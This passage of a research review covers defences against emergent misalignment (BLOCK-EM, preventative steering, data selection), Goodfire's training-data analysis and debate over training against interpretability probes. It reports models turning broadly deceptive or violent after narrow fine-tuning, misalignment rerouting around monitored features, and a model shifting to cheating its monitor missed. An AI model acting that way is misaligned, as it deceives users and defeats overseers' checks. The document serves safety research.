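Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with standard methods on 113 datasets. When they added the autoencoder classifiers to the available methods and used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, average test performance fell slightly. The autoencoder classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

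The researchers then tried an automated method similar to SHIFT. One language model described the eight main features for a task, and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on changed test data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the change in data, so spurious features were not the main reason the classifiers generalised poorly.

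Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders, in which a program removes the features most associated with a cue and measures how much a biased classifier improves. They report that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks in their wider suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the SHIFT benchmark is unreliable. On synthetic data with known features, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When the program removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score lower. These results leave developers without a dependable way to choose an autoencoder for SHIFT, though they don't refute the profession experiment.

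When labels for a concept are available, directions computed from ordinary activations are a strong alternative to autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of controlling a model's output language, in which the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the same method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Adding a language is also a different task from removing a cue.

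Autoencoders are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled or even noticed the cue. In a dataset of human and AI-generated text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an autoencoder feature for punctuation separated the two classes well. They then discovered that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have found the same flaw with logistic regression, since its classifier was most active on punctuation when they ran it over ordinary text. But that classifier combines all its cues into a single direction, whereas an autoencoder can list several cues separately for a person to keep or remove.

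## Restraining a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes a cue that a classifier has already learned to use. A developer who fine-tunes a language model can intervene earlier by constraining the model's internal state so it never picks up the unwanted concept. Researchers have tested this mostly on emergent misalignment, where a model learns one narrow kind of harmful behaviour and then starts to behave badly in many other situations.

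### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one version of DeepSeek-V3.1 on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

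Here too, two rules fit the same data. A model can reproduce the training examples by learning to write flawed code, or by becoming the kind of assistant that deceives its users. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) calls these narrow and broad learning. Some evidence suggests that models learn the broad rule more easily because it requires a smaller change to the weights.

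The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Harmful advice affects much smaller models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code made 4% of its answers to general questions misaligned, while fine-tuning it on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice made between 20% and 26% misaligned.

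### BLOCK-EM: penalising the growth of chosen features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, look for features that control misalignment, then discourage fine-tuning from strengthening them. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, which reads the output of layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice with no defence, to produce a misaligned model for comparison. They then chose features in three stages, using 44 prompts designed to elicit misbehaviour:

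1. Run both models on the prompts and compare each feature's average activation. Keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer with each feature, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation at every token. Pushing the feature the way fine-tuning pushed it should induce misbehaviour in the original model, and pushing it the other way should repair the misaligned one. Keep about 80 features that do this best.
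3. Try a range of steering strengths for each remaining feature. Compare the features at the greatest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the best 20.

The steering tests matter because a feature can change during fine-tuning without causing any misbehaviour. When the researchers skipped these tests and used the 20 features that had changed most, the defence was only partly effective. Using 20 random features instead had no effect.

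Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, with a frozen copy of that model processing the same text. Let zₖ be the activation of feature k in the model being trained and bₖ its activation in the frozen copy. K⁺ contains the chosen features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall. For each token in the training answers, the penalty is

sum over K⁺ of max(0, zₖ − bₖ)² + sum over K⁻ of max(0, bₖ − zₖ)²

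and training minimises

fine-tuning loss + λ × average penalty

Suppose a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy. If training raises it to 5, the penalty is 9, but if training lowers it to 1, the penalty is zero. The feature can still respond to text as it did before fine-tuning, and features outside the chosen set can change freely. Randomly reassigning features between K⁺ and K⁻ made the defence much weaker, so the direction of the penalty matters.

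Two other language models judged the answers to 29 new prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40%. The share was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with little additional incoherence.

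The researchers also used the 20 features from the financial model when fine-tuning on six other kinds of data, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. With λ at 13,000, emergent misalignment was 93% lower on average than with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by 4.14% in relative terms, so a model that had followed its task in 80% of answers would now do so in about 77%.

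This is a demanding test because the models were fine-tuned to give bad advice. The defended models mostly kept the narrow behaviour and lost the broad one. The transfer between domains is good evidence that the features represent something more general than bad financial advice.

### How the misalignment came back

In these experiments the model went through the training data once. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. After two passes with λ at 3,000, one model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

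The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model had become misaligned without strengthening the blocked features. A developer monitoring only those features would have missed the change. Recovery of a behaviour through features or layers that a constraint does not cover is called rerouting.

Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the layers above layer 20, whose weights the penalty does not directly affect, so changes to those layers can't be the only cause. The features may also have changed their meaning during training. This is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, but overall reconstruction could stay good even if a few features had changed.

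Patching gave more direct evidence. The researchers ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and, for every token generated, replaced the misaligned model's state at layer 20 with the original model's. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The layers above layer 20 kept their fine-tuned weights, so those weights could not produce the misalignment without a signal already present at layer 20. But patching replaces the whole state, so it can't show which directions carried that signal, and it would presumably also remove much of what the model was meant to learn.

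The researchers then repeated their search on the misaligned model and found 20 new features in the same layer. On average, steering with these features had about 60% of the effect of steering with the original ones. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, including newly found ones, kept misalignment lower over several passes. Larger sets generally suppress more misalignment, so the set's size may explain some of the improvement.

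The most likely explanation is that the model learned to use other directions in layer 20 for the same purpose. A state in this model has 4,096 dimensions, so there are many alternatives to the 20 features. Gradient routing provides a part of the network where unwanted behaviour can develop, whereas BLOCK-EM only blocks some of the places where it could develop, while the training data still favours it.

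### Preventative steering: supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach, adding the unwanted trait to the model's activations while it trains. Kaczér and colleagues describe the procedure for the trait "evil". They ask the model a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once with a prompt that tells it to be helpful. Another model checks that the answers show the intended behaviour. At a chosen layer l, they average the activations over the tokens of each set of answers and subtract:

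e = average activation in evil answers − average activation in helpful answers

This difference is called a persona vector. During fine-tuning, the activation h at that layer becomes h + αe, where e is the persona vector and α sets the strength. The vector is no longer added after training.

A one-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the model predicts the training examples best when its state measures 5 along the trait direction. The weights supply an amount w, which starts at 0, and the vector supplies α. If the loss is ½(w + α − 5)², gradient descent moves w towards 5 − α:

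| Supplied by the vector, α | Initial pressure on w | w after training | Trait once the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

At the end of training, the total is 5 in every row, so the model would show the trait in full if the developer left the vector in place. Removing the vector leaves only what the weights have learned. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses an instruction for the same purpose. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves it out after training.

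*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this account describes a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and had another model score its evilness from 0 to 100. Without a defence, it scored about 92. Adding the persona vector at layer 20 lowered the score to 63 at strength 1, 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9. A random vector as long as the persona vector at strength 2 gave almost no protection.

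The researchers also measured whether gradient descent would move the activations towards the trait or away from it. The training data pushed them towards evil without the vector, but away from evil with the vector at strength 2, as in the last row of the table. After training, with the vector removed, the model's activations pointed less towards evil than the original model's. Steering also removed much of the trait from a model that had already learned it, while inoculation prompting had a much smaller effect.

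To test whether the direction of this push mattered, Grant and colleagues controlled it during training, without adding a vector. When they forced it away from evil, one pass through the malicious answers produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90. When they forced it towards evil, even harmless training data produced a score of 98, although the model's answers also became much less coherent.

However, the one-dimensional account is incomplete. Deleting the push along the persona vector left the undefended model's score at 90, so the model must have been able to learn the trait through other directions. Deleting the push during preventative steering raised the score from 24 to 43, which weakened the defence but did not eliminate it. Part of the protection must therefore come from some other effect of the vector.

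Preventative steering lowered the training loss only at strengths up to 1. At higher strengths the loss rose, but protection kept improving. The example above behaves in the same way, because setting α to 8 supplies too much of the trait at first and training has to compensate. A common explanation of preventative steering is that the vector accounts for the trait in the training data, leaving less for the weights to learn. This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that the vector should lower the loss.

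Stronger steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and checked whether the model would learn the capitals but not the malice. A model trained without the vector wrote 99% in capitals, and one trained with the vector at strength 2 wrote 51%. At strength 3 or above, steering prevented nearly all of the malice but also blocked the capitals.

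Results for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, are mixed. Grant and colleagues' method lowered the hallucination score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 99 to 86. Chen and Arditi had more success when they taught the same model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%. Adding a hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, with 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector whenever the model ran, after ordinary fine-tuning, reduced hallucination by as much but left accuracy at only 37%.

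This could be because Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true facts, while Grant and colleagues steered one layer and trained on answers that showed the trait.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. A good defence should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow task in the data even if that task is undesirable, leave harmless learning unaffected and keep the answers coherent. They tested five approaches:

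- a KL penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities
- LDIFS, a penalty on the squared distance between the new and original activations
- preventative steering with an "evil" vector
- inoculation prompting
- mixing in ordinary examples of helpful answers, equal to 5% of the training data.

The table shows results in per cent. The first three columns are for Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. "Changed arithmetic" is accuracy on sums in which the four arithmetic operators have swapped meanings. The last column is the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school maths problems after reinforcement learning. It scored 66.3% before training.

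| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad medical advice learned | Changed arithmetic | Maths after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 | 37.7 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 20.2 | 11.1 | 51.3 | 37.7 | not reported |
| Preventative steering | 0.2 | 1.9 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
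| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 4.8 | 52.5 | 38.4 | 91.0 |
| Random extra data | 4.4 | 13.3 | 52.0 | 38.2 | 91.3 |
| Selected extra data | 1.5 | 10.6 | 52.4 | 38.5 | not reported |

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the changed arithmetic at all, because the correct answers differed too much from the original model's outputs. Preventative steering reduced misalignment the most, by 96.6% on average over four harmful datasets, but it also weakened narrow learning on three of them.

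Its failure in reinforcement learning was more serious. Even with the vector at strength 1, accuracy after training was 66%, no better than before training. At strength 5, which was used elsewhere in the table, it fell to 38%. One likely reason is that the vector makes the model's own attempts worse, leaving it few correct answers to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answers come from the dataset, so the vector can't make them worse.

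The best overall method involved no change to the model's internal state. Kaczér and colleagues scored each possible extra example by how much harder it was for misaligned models to predict than for the original model:

score = (misaligned loss − original loss) / (original loss + a small constant)

Both losses are averages per token, so an example with a misaligned loss of 1.5 and an original loss of 1 scores about 0.5. The misaligned models were trained on other harmful datasets, so the method did not require seeing the customer's data in advance. The researchers also removed refusals, which otherwise dominated the top of the ranking and made the model's general answers less coherent. The selected data reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average and left narrow learning intact.

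The advantage was less clear in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, adding selected data left 7.9% of the model's general answers misaligned. Steering left only 0.4% misaligned, but it also blocked almost all of the narrow learning. Selected data did no better than random data on two of the four datasets until the researchers added much more of it. Most of the figures for both models come from single runs, and the reinforcement learning test used only random extra data.

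This comparison did not include BLOCK-EM. In their own tests, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that it gave a better balance between safety and the fine-tuning task than preventative steering, inoculation prompting or a KL penalty, but they did not compare it with extra data.

### What a developer should measure

A developer should measure the unwanted trait with both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, the share rose to 25%. In models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful examples, similar cues could still bring out misalignment.

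This is a reason to be cautious about the success of extra data. Kaczér and colleagues added an even smaller amount of helpful data, so some of their models may also have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts. However, Dubiński and colleagues did not test data selected to counter misalignment, which might work better. They found the same problem with inoculation prompting, where even a system prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour.

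Behaviour unrelated to the trait can change even more than the trait itself. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on hallucinated or sycophantic answers while adding the matching vector. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut harmful compliance from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score fell only to 77.3%. Most of the drop in compliance occurred at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%.

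Steering may have done this mainly by counteracting damage from the training data. Without steering, harmful compliance was 72% after training on hallucinated answers but only 20% after training on sycophantic ones. This side effect was beneficial but unintended, and others were less favourable. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering against sycophancy raised harmful compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark, XSTest, fell slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

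The models' general knowledge scores barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are uncertain. The large fall in compliance after hallucination steering is more convincing because it appeared in all three models.

Tests of a defence should include a wanted behaviour that ought to generalise. If the only wanted behaviour is narrow and the only unwanted behaviour is broad, a defence can score well just by limiting all generalisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Inoculation Adapters* and use training data with two traits that both generalise. In one test, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. A good defence should let the model learn to answer other questions in French without becoming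 misaligned.

In nine tests of this kind, the KL penalty performed worst, while preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best balance among the existing methods. The researchers' own method did somewhat better on average, though the margin was uncertain. They first train a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, then keep those weights fixed during fine-tuning and remove them afterwards. The simplest version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did.

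These measurements should continue throughout training, since BLOCK-EM looked successful after one pass and failed after more. Testing saved checkpoints can also show when to stop. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment from insecure code, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable. Stopping at that checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task in five of the seven runs.

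Early stopping was less reliable with medical data, where it avoided a related loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases. A model that seems aligned at an early checkpoint may also still be misaligned on some prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave adversarial prompts to a version of Qwen3-235B whose training they had stopped early, it behaved much like the fully trained one.

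## Choosing what each training example teaches

Developers can restrain a concept during fine-tuning only if they know beforehand which one to restrain. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying and training models from the inside, wants developers to see what a model would learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep. It calls this broader aim intentional design.

### Splitting a gradient into named parts

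Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. The gradient combines both lessons in one long vector.

To separate them, the company uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. At each token, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, f the direction of a feature and a the feature's activation. The feature's score for the text is

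average over tokens of a × (f · g)

A score far from zero means strengthening or weakening the feature would noticeably change the loss on this text. SHIFT uses the same estimate, apart from the sign, to find a classifier's influential features. Because each feature has a label, the scores give a readable list of what the text would teach. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So".

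Other researchers work with the gradients of the weights. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes a method that computes one gradient for each training document, rescales it to allow for how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and breaks it down into a few components shared across documents. The best components correspond to recognisable behaviours. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) covers a method that targets a single chosen feature by compressing gradients from factual and counterfactual examples into one number and learning the corresponding change to the weights. Applying that change permanently alters the model's behaviour.

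### Why removing the pirate part fails

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the split-up gradient and training on the rest fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept.

For example, suppose a model's amount of pirate speech is u + 0.2v, where u and v are weights that start at zero, and the amount in the training texts is 1. Ordinary gradient descent mainly increases u, and stops at u = 0.96 and v = 0.19. If the developer deletes the gradient for u, the error remains, so v grows to 5. Learning is 26 times slower at first, but the model ends up with just as much pirate speech. If something else supplies the full amount of 1 during training, as in preventative steering, both gradients are zero and neither weight changes.

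The essay gives no measurements for the pirate example, but earlier experiments support the claim. Grant and colleagues deleted the push along the "evil" vector, but their model still became evil. BLOCK-EM's penalty on chosen features failed when training ran longer.

Goodfire's alternative is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients). *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, describes this as shaping the loss landscape. The company says it has algorithms that can make a model learn the maths but not the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe them. Goodfire names gradient routing and preventative steering among its inspirations, and acknowledges that its current techniques mostly handle simple behaviours and that features may change their meaning during training.

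### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire has published much more detail about a related method for whole datasets. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studies preference data, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The paper's main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs and comes from the developers of the open Olmo models.

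The method predicts the effect of DPO before anyone runs it:

1. Run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in every pair, and group the features that tend to be active together.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was the chosen one.
3. In each group of pairs, calculate how much more often each group of features is active in chosen answers than in rejected ones.
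4. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset, and keep only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Suppose refusal features are active in 20% of the chosen answers about weapons and 50% of the rejected ones, a difference of −30 points. If the difference elsewhere is −5 points, subtracting it leaves −25 points, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse questions about weapons less often.

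Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, highlights this figure. A second version, which groups the pairs by prompt and looks for changes specific to each kind of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. One likely reason is that many of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

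The higher figure is impressive, but the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself. The figure therefore shows that the method can predict what a model learns from the data, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave on unfamiliar prompts.

The method also revealed lessons that the dataset's developers presumably never intended. Some pairs favoured answers that complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and DPO made models more likely to comply with harmful requests in standard safety tests. When a user asked about a thriller character who had illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the original model refused, while the trained one tried to help. Other pairs taught the model to flatter users who sent it nonsensical physics theories, or to offer links that were almost always invented. One group consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas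 in a pond and kill the fish, a subject that a developer is unlikely to have a test for.

### Taking a concept out of the reward

Bhalla and colleagues explain these side effects with a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising changes to the model. The best possible trained model satisfies

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward adds up separate contributions from several concepts, each concept multiplies the probability by its own factor. Suppose being correct multiplies it by 3 and using bold text multiplies it by 2. A correct answer in bold then gains a factor of 6 over a wrong answer in plain text, even if the developer cared only about correctness. The aim is to divide out the factor of 2, which the researchers call explaining away the concept. They describe four ways to do it:

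| Method | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes examples or tokens whose preference depends on the concept |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the concept |
| Activation steering | The developer adds the concept's direction to the activations |
| Reward shaping | The developer subtracts λ × (a score for the concept) from the reward |

The researchers first planted a concept by altering the answers to 5% of the prompts at two stages of training so that the good answers mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to general test questions. The interventions made these mentions much less frequent. In similar tests with broader traits, such as cheerfulness, removing individual tokens was less reliable than the other methods.

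In a test on unaltered data, DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, dashes and horizontal lines, which a program can count without another model's judgement. Reward shaping and token filtering were the best at returning formatting to its earlier level while preserving accuracy, though the results depended on the tool used to detect the concept. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, so these concepts are evidently not independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Sparse autoencoder features confined the change better but had a weaker effect on the target.

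Reward shaping also did best at restoring safeguards. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop a model from learning something, whereas a larger λ can push it further in the opposite direction. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement here, so the researchers left it out of the results.

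Behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt were much harder to prevent, and for now Goodfire's method is better at finding unwanted behaviours than at removing them. The researchers tried to stop the model from learning four such behaviours: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links. The best interventions reduced these behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial. Even after the researchers filtered out the fan fiction, DPO made the model more inclined to write it. Data from an earlier stage of training contained many more similar stories, so other preference pairs may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

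### Patterning

Filtering selects examples by the concepts they contain. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead use measurements of the network's internal structure to calculate which examples to emphasise.

Let μ be a list of numbers that describe this structure, such as how far the weights of each attention head can vary before the loss rises. Let h be the weights given to different kinds of training example. For small changes,

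dμ = χ dh

Each entry of the matrix χ is a susceptibility, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. To estimate the susceptibility of an attention head to one example, the researchers sample many small variations of the head's weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. They then calculate

susceptibility = −Cov(increase in overall loss, loss on the example − overall loss)

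across the samples. To find the data that would produce a desired change in structure, they solve the first equation in reverse:

dh = χ⁺ dμ(target)

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Of the changes to the data that come as close as possible to the target, it gives the smallest. Suppose χ = [[0, 2], [2, 0]], so examples of type A raise only the second structural number and examples of type B raise only the first. To lower the first by 1 and raise the second by 1, the developer gives type A 0.5 more weight and type B 0.5 less. If no mixture of the available examples affects a structure, the method cannot change it.

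The first experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters and two attention layers. Such models develop an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated phrases, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat ... the". Earlier work had found that one pattern in χ linked this circuit to a set of tokens in the training text, so Wang and Murfet trained new models with those tokens weighted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as heavily. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Higher weights made it form sooner and more strongly, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The more useful result is that the susceptibilities identified those tokens, since it's not surprising that a model fails to learn a skill when the tokens that call for it have no weight in training.

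The second experiment is closer to the problem of the duck on the lawn. Small transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets as correct or incorrect, using training data that fits two rules. One accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting:

| Sequence | In the training data? | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
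| `(())` | yes | accept | accept |
| `(())))`, "almost nested" | yes | reject | reject |
| `))()`, "almost equal" | yes | reject | reject |
| `())(` | no, test only | accept | reject |

When two solutions fit the data equally well, the theory behind patterning predicts that training will favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how tightly the data constrains the weights around a solution. A low value is a kind of simplicity, because it means that many nearby settings of the weights work equally well. The prediction strictly applies only to Bayesian inference, and its extension to ordinary training is a hypothesis.

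Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models that ranged from using the nesting rule to using the equal-count rule. "Almost nested" sequences should make the nesting rule more complex, and "almost equal" sequences should make the equal-count rule more complex. They added more of one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 new models on each dataset. With the original data, models classified 31% of the test sequences correctly on average. Adding "almost nested" sequences lowered this to 0.4%, and all 100 models used the equal-count rule. Adding "almost equal" sequences raised it to 49.7%.

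Both rules give the same answer for every added sequence, so the new data changed the inductive bias without providing direct evidence about which rule was right. The second intervention worked, but its "almost equal" sequences, which were meant to make the equal-count rule more complex, made both rules simpler, especially nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that describes small changes.

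The method also needs networks that already follow each rule. To apply it this way to the bird photographs, a developer would first have to train some classifiers that use the bird and others that use the background.

### Can a tool used in training still serve as a test?

Using interpretability tools in training is controversial. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known objections. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique" because developers need them to detect misbehaviour. If training teaches the model to evade the tool, the developer can no longer rely on it for that purpose.

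Goodfire agrees that a model will learn to fool a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from activations, if developers send gradients through it. But the company argues that other designs can avoid this problem, and its main evidence is an experiment on hallucination. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT to find factual claims in the model's answers and flag those that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for high grades. These grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text.

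In this kind of reinforcement learning, the reward is just a number, so no gradient passes through the probe. Because the probe reads only the frozen copy's activations, the model being trained also can't earn a higher reward by representing the same text differently, and has to change the text instead.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which also made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The original model reduced hallucinations by about 31% when it used the same probes and inserted its own repairs. Most of the 58% reduction therefore depended on running probes while the model wrote, and the lasting effect of training was much smaller.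 The trained model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so saying less doesn't explain its improvement.

The results suggest that the model did not learn to fool the probes. The grading probes were about as useful for choosing good repairs when they read the trained model's activations as when they read the frozen copy's. The improvement was also not just in the probes' scores, because a separate model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the hallucinations. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent mistakes it made could have affected both the probes and the hallucination counts.

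*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement of the experiment, calls the result a first data point, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change it. A frozen copy does not protect against text that misleads the probe. Byrnes points out that if a model happens to deceive in a way a detector misses, reinforcement learning will make it do so more often. Hallucination is a fairly easy case because the model can earn a reward honestly by withdrawing a claim. Reward hacking is harder. When Ward and colleagues penalised a model for detected cheating, it switched to a kind their monitor missed.

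Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but defends research on a different design, modelled on the brain. This design would store beliefs and desires separately, which current language models do not do. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs, and a reward based on that reading would update only the desires, so training would not directly change what the tool reads. Byrnes thinks this avoids the most obvious failure but might still fail in less direct ways.

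Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A final test can use slower tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model. The company acknowledges that many successful tools are based on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, so a change that makes one fail may make others fail too.

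An experiment by Bhalla and colleagues gives some reason for concern, because steering the chosen answers towards refusal during training made the refusal direction less effective at controlling the trained model. A new direction computed from the trained model was also less effective than the original had been before training, but the drop was smaller. The damage was smaller when they steered the rejected answers instead, which explained refusal away rather than trying to amplify it. These tests measured control rather than detection, and both directions came from the same kind of tool. Goodfire describes its plan for separate tools as hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a frontier model.
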